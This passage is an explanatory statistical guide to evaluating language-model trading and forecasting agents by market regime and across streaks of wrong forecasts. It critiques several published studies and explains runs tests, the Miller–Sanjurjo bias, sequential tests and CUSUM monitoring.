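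The bootstrap only resamples days already in the record. If all of them come from a calm, rising market, even a narrow interval doesn't show how well the model would forecast in a volatile or falling market.

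## Performance in calm, volatile, rising and falling markets

An evaluator has to split a forecaster's record by regime to learn how it performs in different markets. Hit rates can differ between regimes even when the forecaster's skill stays the same, because volatility affects how often the market rises.

### Volatility and the chance of an "up" day

If daily returns follow a bell curve with average μ and volatility σ, the chance of a rise is

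P(up) = Φ(μ ÷ σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Higher volatility brings the ratio closer to zero and the chance of a rise closer to 50%. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed that predictable volatility therefore makes the direction of returns partly predictable too, provided that the average return isn't zero.

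The table uses an assumed average return of 0.04% a day, or about 10% a year. The effect is larger over a month of 21 trading days because drift matters more over longer horizons.

| Daily volatility | Chance of an "up" day | Chance of an "up" month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (calm) | 52.7% | 62% |
| 1.0% (typical) | 51.6% | 57% |
| 2.5% (turbulent) | 50.6% | 53% |

These figures are only a rough guide. The lecture-style text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives 0.05% as a stock index's typical mean daily return and 1% as the standard deviation. If returns followed a bell curve, 52.0% of days would be "up" days. The S&P 500's actual share since 1951 is 53.7%, partly because real returns don't follow that curve.

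The formula also assumes a constant average return. If investors demand higher returns in risky periods, μ may rise along with σ, and the chance of a positive return may barely change. Some evidence suggests that volatility does help with forecasting in practice, at least over months. Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, first modelled the size of each month's US stock market return and then the chance that a return of that size would be positive. Their model predicted returns substantially better than ordinary linear regression on data it had not seen.

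With the volatilities in the table, a model that predicts "up" on a randomly chosen 90% of days has a hit rate of 52.2% in a calm market and 50.5% in a turbulent one. The model has no skill in either market, so the drop doesn't mean its forecasting got worse. Its chance hit rate P* falls by the same amount, which is why an evaluator should calculate P* separately for each regime.

Volatility can also lower the hit rate of a skilled forecaster. Suppose a model can tell whether a day's expected return is +0.1% or −0.1%. It will be right on 56.6% of days when daily volatility is 0.6%, but on only 51.6% when it is 2.5%. A trader who follows the model earns an average of 0.1% a day before costs in both cases, because correct calls earn more in a volatile market. But if volatile markets also bring bigger news, so that the model can identify expected returns of +0.4% and −0.4%, its hit rate stays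 at about 56%. We can't tell from theory alone whether a real forecaster's hit rate will fall when volatility rises.

### Labelling regimes without hindsight

Two common measures of volatility are the VIX and realised volatility. The VIX is the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next 30 days, stated as an annual percentage. Dividing it by √252, or about 16, gives a daily figure, so a VIX of 16 corresponds to daily swings of about 1%. Realised volatility is the standard deviation of recent daily returns, for example over the past 30 days. To classify a market as rising or falling, an evaluator can use the sign of the return over a recent period or check whether the price is above its 200-day average.

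All of these are available when the model makes its forecast, as long as the evaluator uses the last value published beforehand. The cut-offs between regimes must also come from earlier data. If an evaluator calls the most volatile third of 2026 "high volatility", the label for a day in March depends on volatility in October.

Naja and colleagues avoided this when they labelled the market for Hygentra's cryptocurrency agents. Their trend label was the direction of Bitcoin's price over the past seven days. They rated volatility over the past 30 days as low, middle or high compared with all earlier values in the record. They then matched each trade to the previous day's label, because a day's closing price doesn't exist when a trade opens during that day.

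Labels assigned without hindsight can still be unevenly distributed. The labels start on February 1, 2026, and Bitcoin fell 14.0% on February 5 alone. Most later days looked calm by comparison, so 112 of the 207 labelled days were classed as "low" volatility and 34 as "high". Several more years of Bitcoin prices would have given steadier cut-offs.

Labelling a period by its own return is much more misleading. Imagine a market that goes up or down by the same amount each day, with equal probability. If an evaluator sorts its 21-day months into rising and falling ones, a rule that always predicts "up" will be right on about 59% of days in the rising months and 41% in the falling ones. The labels produce this whole difference, so it isn't evidence that the rule works in rising markets. Nobody could have used the difference to forecast, because the label is known only at the end of the month.

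### Rising and falling years

Li, Kim and colleagues used this kind of label in FINSABER, their long backtest of the trading agents FinMem and FinAgent. They called a calendar year a bull year if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, a bear year if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. They then averaged each strategy's Sharpe ratio within each group of years.

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
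|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both agents did worse than buy and hold in both kinds of year. Every strategy faced the same years, so labeling those years in hindsight doesn't explain the shortfall. The labeling explains most of the difference between the columns, though, because any strategy that holds stocks tends to do well in years picked for their gains.

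The bear column covers only 2008, the one year between 2004 and 2023 that meets the threshold. The closest other year was 2022, when the index fund SPY lost 18.6%, according to Wang. The figures average over many stocks, but those stocks all went through the same financial crisis, so the figures are better evidence of how the agents handled 2008 than of how they handle falling markets in general.

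Li, Kim and colleagues write that FinAgent halved the bear-market shortfall relative to buy and hold, but their figures contradict this. FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was −0.38, worse than buy and hold's −0.28. They may have meant a comparison with FinMem, which fell 0.69 short of buy and hold, while FinAgent fell 0.10 short.

Sharpe ratios can't establish their other conclusion, that the agents were too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. A portfolio that always keeps half its money in Treasury bills has the same Sharpe ratio as one fully invested, because its excess return and its volatility both halve. FinAgent's low ratio in bull years therefore points to badly timed trades, trading costs or idle cash that earned no interest. To show that an agent was too cautious, a researcher has to report how much stock it held.

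### The crash of 2020

Wang reported the stock holdings of the agents in rta-bench-1 through the crash of early 2020 and the rebound, which took SPY to a new high by August. In the blind runs, their average share in stocks was as follows.

| Date | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|
| February 19, the market's peak | 69% |
| March 23, the market's low | 14% |
| End of June, after most of the rebound | 42% |

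The agents held an average of 49% of their money in stocks in 2020. Their share in stocks was 20 points above that just before the crash and 35 points below it just before the rebound, so their timing was wrong both times. GPT-5.6 Luna gained an average of 0.9% over the year in six runs, while SPY gained 17.2%.

Each prompt given to the agents described the market as risk-on, neutral, uncertain or risk-off, and included the readings behind that label, such as SPY's trend and the VIX. But these readings reflect what has already happened. Much of a fall may be over before they clearly signal danger, and they can keep signaling it well into a recovery.

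News headlines didn't help the agents exit the market sooner. In six pairs of runs with two models, the agents with headlines lost 16.6% between the peak and the low, and those without lost 15.9%. The 95% interval for the difference was −3.2 to +2.3 percentage points.

Slow reactions don't fully explain the poor result, though. A trend-following rule that also relied on past prices gained 67.4% in 2020 trading the same list of stocks. Part of that gain came from choosing the stocks with hindsight, but the agents had the same advantage.

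In the slower decline of 2022, the agents looked much better. The six models' average returns ranged from −8.4% to +1.4%, while SPY lost 18.6%. Most of this advantage came from holding less stock. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the worst return, had a market beta of 0.46. That beta alone implies a return of −8.6% (0.46 × −18.6%), almost exactly what it lost, so its smaller loss than SPY's is not a sign of forecasting skill.

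### Volatility and trend in Hygentra's trades

Naja and colleagues conclude that volatility affected the performance of Hygentra's four agents but market direction didn't. The table shows the average return per trade after fees, the number of trades and the number of days for each market label.

| Volatility | Rising market | Falling market | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.240% (703 trades, 65 days) | +0.142% (751 trades, 47 days) | −0.043% |
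| Middle | +0.179% (320 trades, 25 days) | +0.139% (449 trades, 36 days) | +0.156% |
| High | +0.393% (205 trades, 13 days) | −0.034% (199 trades, 21 days) | +0.183% |

A Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the trades by return and checks whether some groups rank higher than others, gave a p-value of 0.002 for the six groups. Differences this large would rarely occur by chance if the trades were independent. Trades that went with the past week's trend, meaning purchases in a rising market and short sales in a falling one, returned 0.057% on average, compared with 0.041% for trades that went against it (p = 0.836).

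These tests don't support the conclusion as stated. The six groups differ in both volatility and trend, so the first test can't separate their effects. In the low-volatility row, the results for the two trends differ by 0.38 points, more than any two of the combined figures in the last column. The second test measures whether trading with the trend was profitable, not whether the agents did better in rising or falling markets. Agent-1's average return did differ by market direction, at +0.02% in falling markets and −0.11% in rising ones. That difference had a p-value of 0.009 and remained significant after Naja and colleagues corrected for testing nine hypotheses.

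A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the agents mostly bet on prices falling. All but one made more short sales than purchases, and Agent-2 sold short in 66% of its trades even when the market was rising. A steady rise in a calm market is the worst setting for short sellers because there are few dips in which they can close their positions at a profit.

Naja and colleagues suggest instead that the agents' strategies need large price swings to reach their profit targets. That can't be the whole reason, because if a price moves at random with no drift, volatility affects how soon it reaches a target or a stop, but not which one it reaches first.

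The p-value of 0.002 is also too low. The test treats the trades as independent, although many happened on the same day, and from May onwards each agent ran in two copies that sometimes held the same position at the same time. Of the 21 days with high volatility and a falling market, 20 were in February, so the results for that group come almost entirely from one month. The pattern also reverses for Agent-2, the most profitable agent, which earned an average of 1.15% per trade in low volatility and 0.58% in high volatility.

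Naja and colleagues report returns by market regime but not hit rates (how often the agents were right). A higher average return in volatile markets could therefore come from bigger price moves alone.

### Hit rates split by volatility

None of the live or post-cutoff tests described so far reports a language model's hit rate separately for calm and volatile days, and such figures seem to be rare elsewhere too. The published evidence therefore doesn't support claims that a model's direction forecasts stay accurate in volatile markets, or claims that they fail.

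Most tests are too short to provide separate figures for calm, volatile, rising and falling markets. Xu and colleagues found ten papers with trading tests on real prices and full dates, and in eight of them the longest continuous test lasted less than a year. It is uncertain how many papers report separate results for different market periods, because Xu and colleagues count four in their text but six in their table, including two that they describe in the text as falling short.

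The closest available figures are for a different kind of model, which combines conventional and quantum-computing methods. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (2025) reports its accuracy at different levels of the VIX. The numbers of correct days can be calculated from the published percentages.

| VIX | Correct days | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
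| Below 15 | 73 of 127 | 57.5% | 49.2% to 65.4% |
| 15 to 25 | 65 of 109 | 59.6% | not given here |
| 25 to 35 | 26 of 39 | 66.7% | 51.5% to 79.2% |
| 35 and above | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 28.0% to 78.7% |

The paper treats the 66.7% hit rate as a sign that the system works best when volatility is high, and recommends larger bets then. But the gap between that and the 57.5% on calm days is only about one standard error. If the true hit rate were the same at every VIX level, differences at least this large would appear about three times in four. Betting more on this evidence would be a mistake, especially because losses are also larger when the VIX is high.

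*Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025) studies language models but compares industries instead of periods. It tested the hypothesis that the index of a volatile sector would be harder for models to beat. In the two test periods, neither the sector's volatility nor the portfolio's was strongly related to performance. Portfolios that trailed their sector index tended to be less volatile relative to that index, but this could simply reflect how much market risk they took. The result is some evidence against the idea that volatility alone makes language models underperform, but it is weak evidence about how they perform when the whole market becomes volatile.

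### Telling the model about the regime

One good reason to give a model information about the market regime is that the same news can be good in one market and bad in another. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of an unexpectedly strong jobs report. Investors may welcome the report as a sign of growth when inflation is falling, but if the economy is overheating, they may expect higher interest rates and sell. A model that always labels strong jobs figures "good" will be wrong in the second case.

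Models don't necessarily adjust their methods on their own when the market changes. *EvolveTrade* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5-mini that could write code to analyse the market. In three separate months with different market conditions, it calculated the same five measures, including 20-day and 60-day returns and annualised volatility, on at least 90% of days. It never calculated some standard measures, such as value at risk, an estimate of how large a loss could be on a bad day. However, the agent's prompt mentioned the measures it kept using, so the experiment may mainly show that the model followed its instructions.

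Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026), in *Regime-Aware Financial Volatility Forecasting via In-Context Learning*, tested whether worked examples from the right regime help. They asked GPT-4o-mini to forecast the next day's squared return, a rough measure of volatility, for the S&P 500, the Nasdaq Composite and the euro–dollar exchange rate. Their method had three steps:

1. On the training data, the model made a forecast, received the correct answer and revised its forecast several times.
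2. The researchers stored the revised forecasts as worked examples and labelled each one high or low volatility, according to what happened the next day.
3. On the test data, they estimated the current regime from the average of the last few squared returns and chose the mix of worked examples to suit it.

The labels in the second step use hindsight, which is harmless because they only sort old examples. The estimate in the third step uses only past data. Without the worked examples, the model's forecasts were reasonable in calm periods and much worse in volatile ones. With the examples, its error on the S&P 500 was about 27% lower than the best conventional method's.

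This result is useful for managing risk, but it doesn't help much in forecasting direction. By the formula at the start of this section, even a trader who knew for certain that tomorrow's volatility would be 2.5% instead of 1% would lower their estimate of the chance of a rise only from 51.6% to 50.6%.

Other designs identify the market regime partly or wholly outside the language model. In *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026), a separate program scores the state of the market and then adjusts the weight given to each language-model agent. In *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026), the system looks up past days that resemble today and favours the trading strategies that worked on them. The language model helps judge the resemblance but doesn't set the portfolio.

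According to the second paper, misidentifying the regime can lead directly to the wrong strategy. Suppose a model is right 56% of the time in calm markets and 48% in volatile ones, and the two are equally common. With perfect labels, a user who follows the model only in calm markets is right 56% of the time. If the labels are right 80% of the time, one in five days labeled calm is really volatile, and the hit rate drops to 54.4%. The user also needs to be confident that the 8-point gap is real.

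A simpler approach is to tell the agent what to do in each regime. Wang added an instruction to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to hold at least 30% cash whenever the market was uncertain or risk-off. The average share in stocks fell by 30.3 points, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. The largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points.

The agent followed the rule reliably, but this limits risk rather than improving forecasts. In Wang's earlier pilot with three models, two sets of rules cut the average share held in stocks in 2022 from 44% to 19% with one set and 15% with the other. This reduction accounted for that year's entire gain. Without the rules, individual decisions were right 37% to 42% of the time, and neither set measurably changed that.

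### Testing for a difference between regimes

Splitting a record makes each part less precise, and the difference between two parts is less precise still. If a record divides into two equal halves, the difference between their hit rates has twice the standard error of the overall hit rate. With unequal parts it is worse. Suppose 200 of 250 daily forecasts fall on calm days and 50 on volatile ones. Near a 50% hit rate, the standard errors are 3.5 and 7.1 points, and the difference has a standard error of

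√(3.5² + 7.1²) = 7.9 points.

If a model is right on 56% of calm days and 45% of volatile ones, the 11-point gap could still be due to chance.

Testing each regime separately doesn't solve this. The evaluator has to test the difference between the regimes' hit rates. If a model is right on 55% of 400 calm days and 54% of 100 volatile days, the first result is 2.0 standard errors above 50% and the second only 0.8. An evaluator who tested each result separately might report that the model works only in calm markets, though the two hit rates are almost the same.

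The difference between regimes should be calculated from margins over chance rather than raw hit rates, where each regime's margin is its hit rate minus P*. If the hit rate is 55% with a P* of 53% in calm markets, and 52% with a P* of 50% in volatile markets, both margins are two percentage points. There is then no sign that the model lost skill, even though its raw hit rate is three points lower in volatile markets.

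To compare two forecasters on the same days, an evaluator can use a test by the economists Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White. It asks whether information available beforehand predicts which forecaster will do better. In its simplest form, the evaluator estimates

d = a + b × V + e,

where d is the first forecaster's score minus the second's on a given day, and V is 1 if the label from the day before was "volatile" and 0 if it was "calm". The first forecaster's average advantage is a on calm days and a + b on volatile days, so the test of interest is whether b differs from zero.

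Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman used the Giacomini–White test this way in *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026). They retrained a forecaster, which was not itself a language model, using grades that three language models gave its decisions. Its average error in forecasting the next day's share price fell from 0.61% to 0.54%, and the test showed that the improvement was in volatile markets. This is evidence about the size of that system's price errors, not its hit rate.

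Regimes also last for weeks, so ordinary significance tests overstate the evidence for a performance gap between them. One remedy is to shift the whole sequence of regime labels forward by a random number of days, moving labels that run off the end back to the start, and recalculate the gap. Repeating this shows how large a gap can arise by chance when the labels are unrelated to the forecasts but still come in long stretches. The evaluator can then check whether the actual gap is larger than 95% of the gaps from shifted labels.

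The significance tests also need to be corrected for the number of comparisons. Three levels of volatility, two trends and four models make 24 groups, and at least one will probably look significant by chance. Naja and colleagues used the Holm correction for their nine tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 9, the next with 0.05 ÷ 8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. Five of the nine results remained significant.

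Showing that a model does worse whenever markets are volatile requires data from several separate volatile periods with different causes. If all 50 volatile days come from the same sell-off, a significant gap shows only that the model did worse in that sell-off, perhaps because it misjudged one central bank or one industry, and no formula can correct for this. When a model is tested only on dates after its knowledge cutoff, the test may not include more than one volatile period.

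## What a run of wrong forecasts shows and when to stop relying on the model

Long runs of wrong forecasts are common even for good forecasters, although users often start to doubt a model after one. Someone who makes 250 daily forecasts in a year and is right 55% of the time has about a 20% chance of being wrong at least eight times in a row at some point that year.

### How long streaks get by chance

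Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, explains the calculation using coin tosses. Let p be the chance of a miss. A streak of misses can start only on the first call or straight after a hit, and n calls contain about n × (1 − p) hits. The chance that the next R calls are all wrong is p^R, so the expected number of streaks of at least R misses is about

N = n × (1 − p) × p^R.

Streaks start almost independently, so the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number of streaks. For the 55% forecaster, N is 250 × 0.55 × 0.45⁸ = 0.23, so the chance is about 21%. For a coin-flipper, the chance is about 39%. The web page *probability of long runs* (2012) has a few lines of Python code for this approximation. Recursion formulas such as those of Schilling (1990) can provide the exact values, which are about one percentage point lower.

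| Misses in a row within 250 calls | 60% forecaster | 55% forecaster | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 79% | 93% | 99% |
| At least 6 | 46% | 69% | 87% |
| At least 7 | 22% | 40% | 63% |
| At least 8 | 9% | 20% | 38% |
| At least 10 | 2% | 4% | 11% |

Setting N to 1 gives the typical length of the longest streak, which is about six misses for the 55% forecaster and seven for the coin-flipper. A user whose rule is to drop a model after five straight misses will probably drop it within a year, even if the model is right 60% of the time.

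### How much eight misses prove

A likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations predict what happened. Eight particular calls all fail with probability 0.5⁸ for a coin-flipper and 0.45⁸ for a 55% forecaster, so the likelihood ratio is

(0.50 ÷ 0.45)⁸ = 2.3.

Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of skill at 30%, down from 50%. That is a substantial drop, but it is far from proof that the model lacks skill.

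A model's full record usually matters more than a run of misses. If a model was right on 137 of 250 calls, that record is 3.2 times as likely to come from a forecaster with a 55% hit rate as from a coin-flipper, even if eight of the misses came in a row. When calls are independent, the order of hits and misses contains no information about the hit rate, so the streak counts only as eight of the 113 misses.

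Users also tend to notice a streak first and calculate its probability afterwards. A forecaster that is right 55% of the time has about a 1 in 600 chance of missing eight calls chosen in advance. But the streak could have started almost anywhere in the year, and the chance of eight straight misses at some point in the year is 20%. For someone who follows five unrelated assets, the chance of such a streak in at least one of them is about 68%.

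Schilling gives the extreme example of a roulette wheel at the Monte Carlo casino that landed on black 26 times in a row in 1913. The chance of this in any particular 26 spins is about 1 in 68 million. But Schilling guesses that honest roulette wheels have made half a billion spins in all of history, and the longest run of one colour in that many spins should be about 27.

### Why errors cluster

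These probabilities assume that each call succeeds or fails independently. A streak of misses is much stronger evidence for an explanation that makes long streaks more likely. Suppose a model keeps predicting "down" in a market that rises on 70% of days. Its chance of missing eight calls in a row is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, which is 34 times the chance for a working model that is right 55% of the time.

A change of market regime can cause a run of wrong forecasts if the model's method stops working, although hit rates can also fall in volatile markets without any loss of skill. A model that leans towards one answer can have such a run in any market, because a model that nearly always predicts a rise will be wrong nearly every time the market falls. The three leading models tested by Guo and colleagues predicted far more rises than occurred. The two smaller models were more extreme before their special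 training, predicting a rise in 72% and 76% of cases.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied trading agents on two cryptocurrency platforms built by their employer, DX Research Group, and found a similar lean. On the newer platform, where most accounts traded with simulated money, about 78% of new positions in mid-August 2026 were bets on a rise, compared with about 60% for a sample of human traders on the exchange whose prices it used. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy instructions that had already been deleted, and was still citing them three weeks later. Those 31 trades are close to a single decision repeated, because they were all based on the same outdated instructions.

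Overlapping forecast periods create streaks because consecutive forecasts cover mostly the same days. If a model makes a 20-day forecast every day in a market with no drift, and one forecast is wrong, the next will also be wrong about 90% of the time if the model keeps predicting the same direction. Eight misses in a row may therefore count as only one wrong forecast about one month.

Missing or outdated data can also make a model wrong repeatedly. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found chatbots combining 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, and repeating an old final score underneath new calculations. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) examined the 100 worst errors of a system that forecasts whether announced mergers will go through. GPT-5 sorted them by main cause:

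| Main cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The prompt lacked a decisive fact, or the fact was wrong or out of date | 60 |
| The model gave too little weight to a fact in the prompt | 20 |
| The model saw the right risks but gave the wrong probability | 17 |
| An outside shock that nobody could have foreseen | 3 |

In one case, the system gave a tender offer an 86% chance of success because the prompt didn't mention that the offer was far below the market price. The counts are a good reason to check the data first, but the proportions won't carry over to daily market calls, because a merger's outcome often depends on one fact that someone could have looked up, while tomorrow's index move depends mostly on news that doesn't exist yet. People can also easily find a "missing" fact once they know the outcome.

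Errors can also cluster by type of question. *Prediction Arena* (2026) had models trade on real prediction markets. It describes one model, which made 664 trades and won only 27.9% of its weather bets, as systematically wrong. A user who pooled those weather bets with others could easily have mistaken one persistent weakness for general bad luck. A low win rate isn't always a sign of bad forecasts in such markets, though, because a contract bought at 20 cents needs to win only a little over 20% of the time to be profitable.

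### Several models failing together

Four models that all forecast the same eight days wrongly make 32 wrong forecasts. The likelihood ratio in favour of coin-flipping would be 2.3⁴, or about 29, if the models' errors were independent, but only 2.3 if the models always failed together. With a correlation of 0.8 between their results, the effective sample size of four models is 1.2, so four failures on the same day count as roughly one.

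Models are likely to fail together because they are trained on similar text and given the same news. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, sorted its questions by whether the available evidence pointed towards the eventual outcome. The evidence pointed the wrong way in about a fifth of cases, but those cases accounted for 50% to 54% of the forecasts that four models got on the wrong side of 50%. They also accounted for 49% of the cases where the market price was on the wrong side. When the evidence is misleading, switching to another model is unlikely to help.

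Copies of one model can behave almost as a single trader. In the older of the two systems described by Barton and colleagues, thousands of users funded agents that all ran on the same Qwen model. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same cryptocurrency token within one hour.

Disagreement between models is more informative. If three other models with the same data forecast most of the eight days correctly, the problem probably lies with the model that failed or with how its user set it up.

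### Testing whether misses cluster

The Wald–Wolfowitz runs test measures clustering across a whole record, so the user doesn't have to pick out the most alarming stretch. A "run" here is any unbroken series of hits or of misses. The sequence hit, hit, miss, miss, miss, hit has three runs. Clustered results produce fewer runs than independent ones. With h hits and m misses in n calls, the expected number of runs is

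E = 1 + 2 × h × m ÷ n,

and its variance is (E − 1) × (E − 2) ÷ (n − 1).

Suppose a model has 137 hits and 113 misses. If the results are independent, the expected number of runs is 124.8, with a standard deviation of 7.8. A record with only 108 runs is 2.2 standard deviations below that, and independent results would produce 108 or fewer runs less than 2% of the time. The test can miss mild clustering, however. In a record of 250 calls, it detects a correlation of 0.1 between successive results only about half the time.

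A more direct test is whether the model misses more often after a miss than after a hit. Suppose that in the same record the model missed 59 of the 112 calls that followed a miss (52.7%) and 54 of the 137 that followed a hit (39.4%). The difference of 13.3 percentage points has a standard error of 6.3, so it is 2.1 standard errors above zero. This test nearly repeats the runs test, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

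#### The bias that Miller and Sanjurjo found

In a short record, this second test becomes misleading if it is extended to streaks, for example by checking how often the model missed after five misses in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that if results are independent, the share of misses right after a streak of misses is on average lower than the true miss rate.

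Three coin flips are enough to see why. Each flip is equally likely to be a hit (H) or a miss (M), and we record every result that comes right after a miss. In two of the eight possible sequences, HHH and HHM, no flip follows a miss, so there is nothing to record.

| Sequence | Results after a miss | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| HMH | H | 0 |
| HMM | M | 1 |
| MHH | H | 0 |
| MHM | H | 0 |
| MMH | M, H | 1/2 |
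| MMM | M, M | 1 |

The six shares average 5/12, or 42%, but four of the eight recorded results are misses, which is the expected 50%. The average is too low because it weights each sequence equally, even though the sequences where misses cluster contain more of the recorded results. Someone with a single record faces the same problem, since that record is one draw from the possible sequences.

The bias is only about 0.2 percentage points after a single miss in a record of 250 calls, but it is large after long streaks. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 35%, not 50%. A user who checks a model that guesses at random this way might conclude that it tends to recover after five misses. If a model's misses do cluster, the same bias can hide the clustering. Miller and Sanjurjo showed that this happened in a 1985 basketball study, which found no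 sign that players shoot better after several successes. After correcting for the bias, they found significant streaks in the same data.

The user can correct for this bias by shuffling the order of the hits and misses several thousand times and calculating the share of misses after a streak each time. The shuffled records have the same bias as the real one, which makes the comparison fair. If the real share is higher than in 95% of the shuffled records, that is some evidence that misses cluster.

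The bias can also make forecasters who choose when to forecast look more skilled than they are. Miller and Sanjurjo give the example of someone who predicts that a stock will reverse after each streak of rises or falls. Even if the stock's daily moves are random, this person's expected success rate over a period such as three months is above 50%. A vendor who averages these quarterly success rates could advertise skill that doesn't exist. Pooling the predictions from many quarters before calculating the success rate removes nearly all of the bias.

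### What agents do after losses

There is little direct evidence on runs of wrong forecasts by language models. Published tests generally report how many forecasts were right but not the order of right and wrong ones, and none of the tests of direction forecasts discussed here reports whether one wrong forecast made another more likely. There is a little more evidence on how trading agents behave after losses.

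Naja and colleagues checked whether Hygentra's four agents took more risk after losses. The table shows the median distance from a trade's entry price to its stop.

| Agent | After a win | After one loss | After two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Agent-2 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Agent-3 | 1.25% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Agent-4 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

None of the agents widened its typical stop, which is good evidence that they followed this part of their instructions. They may still have taken more risk, because an agent can double its bet without moving the stop, and most log entries don't record position size.

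Naja and colleagues also concluded that the agents didn't trade more often after losses, because the share of trades that followed a loss differed from the agent's overall loss rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. But these two numbers have to be nearly equal if an agent makes one trade after another. Every trade except the last is followed by another, so if 57% of trades lose, about 57% of the next trades will follow a loss, no matter how quickly the agent makes them. A better test would compare how long the agents waited to trade after losses and after wins.

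*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) suggests that losses can affect a model's decisions. In the experiment, six models played slot machines. When the models could choose how much to bet, five of the six used more language about winning back losses. In some answers after a loss, the model justified a sharp increase in its bet as a way to recover its original money. However, the experiment counted keywords, and slot machines involve no skill, so it is weak evidence about how often a trading agent would do the same.

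*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared 16 agents with strong loss aversion to 16 with weak loss aversion in a simulated stock market. The strongly loss-averse agents were more likely to keep their trading style after losses. Keeping the same style would help an agent whose method is sound but unlucky, but it would prolong a losing streak caused by a method that no longer works.

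Agents may also be quick to sell stocks that have fallen. In Wang's benchmark, the stocks that agents sold tended to be those furthest below their highest price of the past year. This held in all nine combinations of model and test version examined. The agents hadn't necessarily lost money on these stocks, because they could have bought them after most of the fall.

#### Why every repair seems to work

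Al Ridhawi and colleagues had three language models grade their forecasting system, partly on how well it recovered from errors. They flagged any day when the system's error exceeded its average over the previous 20 days by more than one standard deviation. To earn a high grade, the system had to adjust within two trading days and then make better forecasts.

This approach has the advantage of examining the decisions as well as the outcome. But requiring better forecasts afterwards makes the test easier to pass than it looks, because an unusually large error is normally followed by a smaller one, whether or not the system has changed anything.

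If a user rewrites a prompt after eight straight misses, the next eight forecasts will almost always look better, even if the new prompt changed nothing. A model that is right 55% of the time should get about four of them right, and so should a coin flip. A better test is to compare the new prompt with the old one on the same new days, or with the model's long-run hit rate.

### A test that can stop at any time

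A user who keeps checking a model's record can't treat each check as a separate 5% test, because ten equally spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to about 19%. Barton and colleagues report that the p-value for one of their own results went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277, so whether they claimed a discovery would have depended on when they stopped checking.

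The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test allows a check after every call. To compare a 55% forecaster with a coin-flipper, start a score at zero and update it as follows:

- After a hit, add ln(0.55 ÷ 0.50) = 0.095.
- After a miss, add ln(0.45 ÷ 0.50) = −0.105.

The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the user stops the test when the score reaches +2.94 (ln 19), which favours the 55% forecaster, or −2.94 (ln 1/19), which favours the coin-flipper.

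If the true hit rate is 55%, the score rises by an average of only 0.005 per call, so the test takes about 530 calls on average, or just over two years of daily forecasts. It takes about as long if the true rate is 50%. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 1,080 calls. If the true rate is 52.5%, halfway between the two, the sequential test takes about 860 calls on average, because the score has no clear direction.

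Eight straight misses lower the score by 0.84, 29% of the distance from zero to the lower limit. A score starting at zero would reach that limit after 28 straight misses.

These limits apply only if 50% is the right baseline and the calls are independent. If the model's chance hit rate is 52%, 0.52 and 0.48 replace the two 0.50s. A user who scores 50 stock calls a day as if they were independent will reach a limit far too soon. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions as independent made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, and they now count each market day as one observation.

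### Watching for a change

The sequential test assumes that the hit rate stays the same. If a model worked for two years and then stopped working, the test could take a long time to detect the failure, because new misses must first offset the high score the model had built up. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is designed to detect such a change.

A simple running score starts at zero, adds 1 for each miss and subtracts 1 for each hit, but never goes below zero. The user stops and investigates when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Because of the floor at zero, a long good record doesn't delay that decision.

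The table shows the average number of calls needed to raise an alarm at each threshold, starting from zero. The last row shows the rule of stopping after eight misses in a row, for comparison.

| Rule | False alarm at a 55% hit rate | Detection if the rate falls to 50% | Detection if it falls to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 10 | 250 calls | 110 calls | 61 calls |
| CUSUM, threshold 15 | 910 calls | 240 calls | 107 calls |
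| CUSUM, threshold 20 | 2,790 calls | 420 calls | 156 calls |
| Eight misses in a row | 1,080 calls | 510 calls | 263 calls |

With a threshold of 10, someone making daily calls would get a false alarm about once a year and notice a loss of skill after about five months. Raising the threshold to 20 reduces false alarms to one in eleven years, but the person would then need 20 months to notice that the model had become no better than chance. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because the two hit rates are so close together.

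The streak rule gives false alarms about as rarely as the CUSUM with a threshold of 15, but it takes more than twice as long to detect the change because a single lucky hit resets its count to zero. The CUSUM would also respond to a model that missed 15 of 17 calls without ever missing eight in a row.

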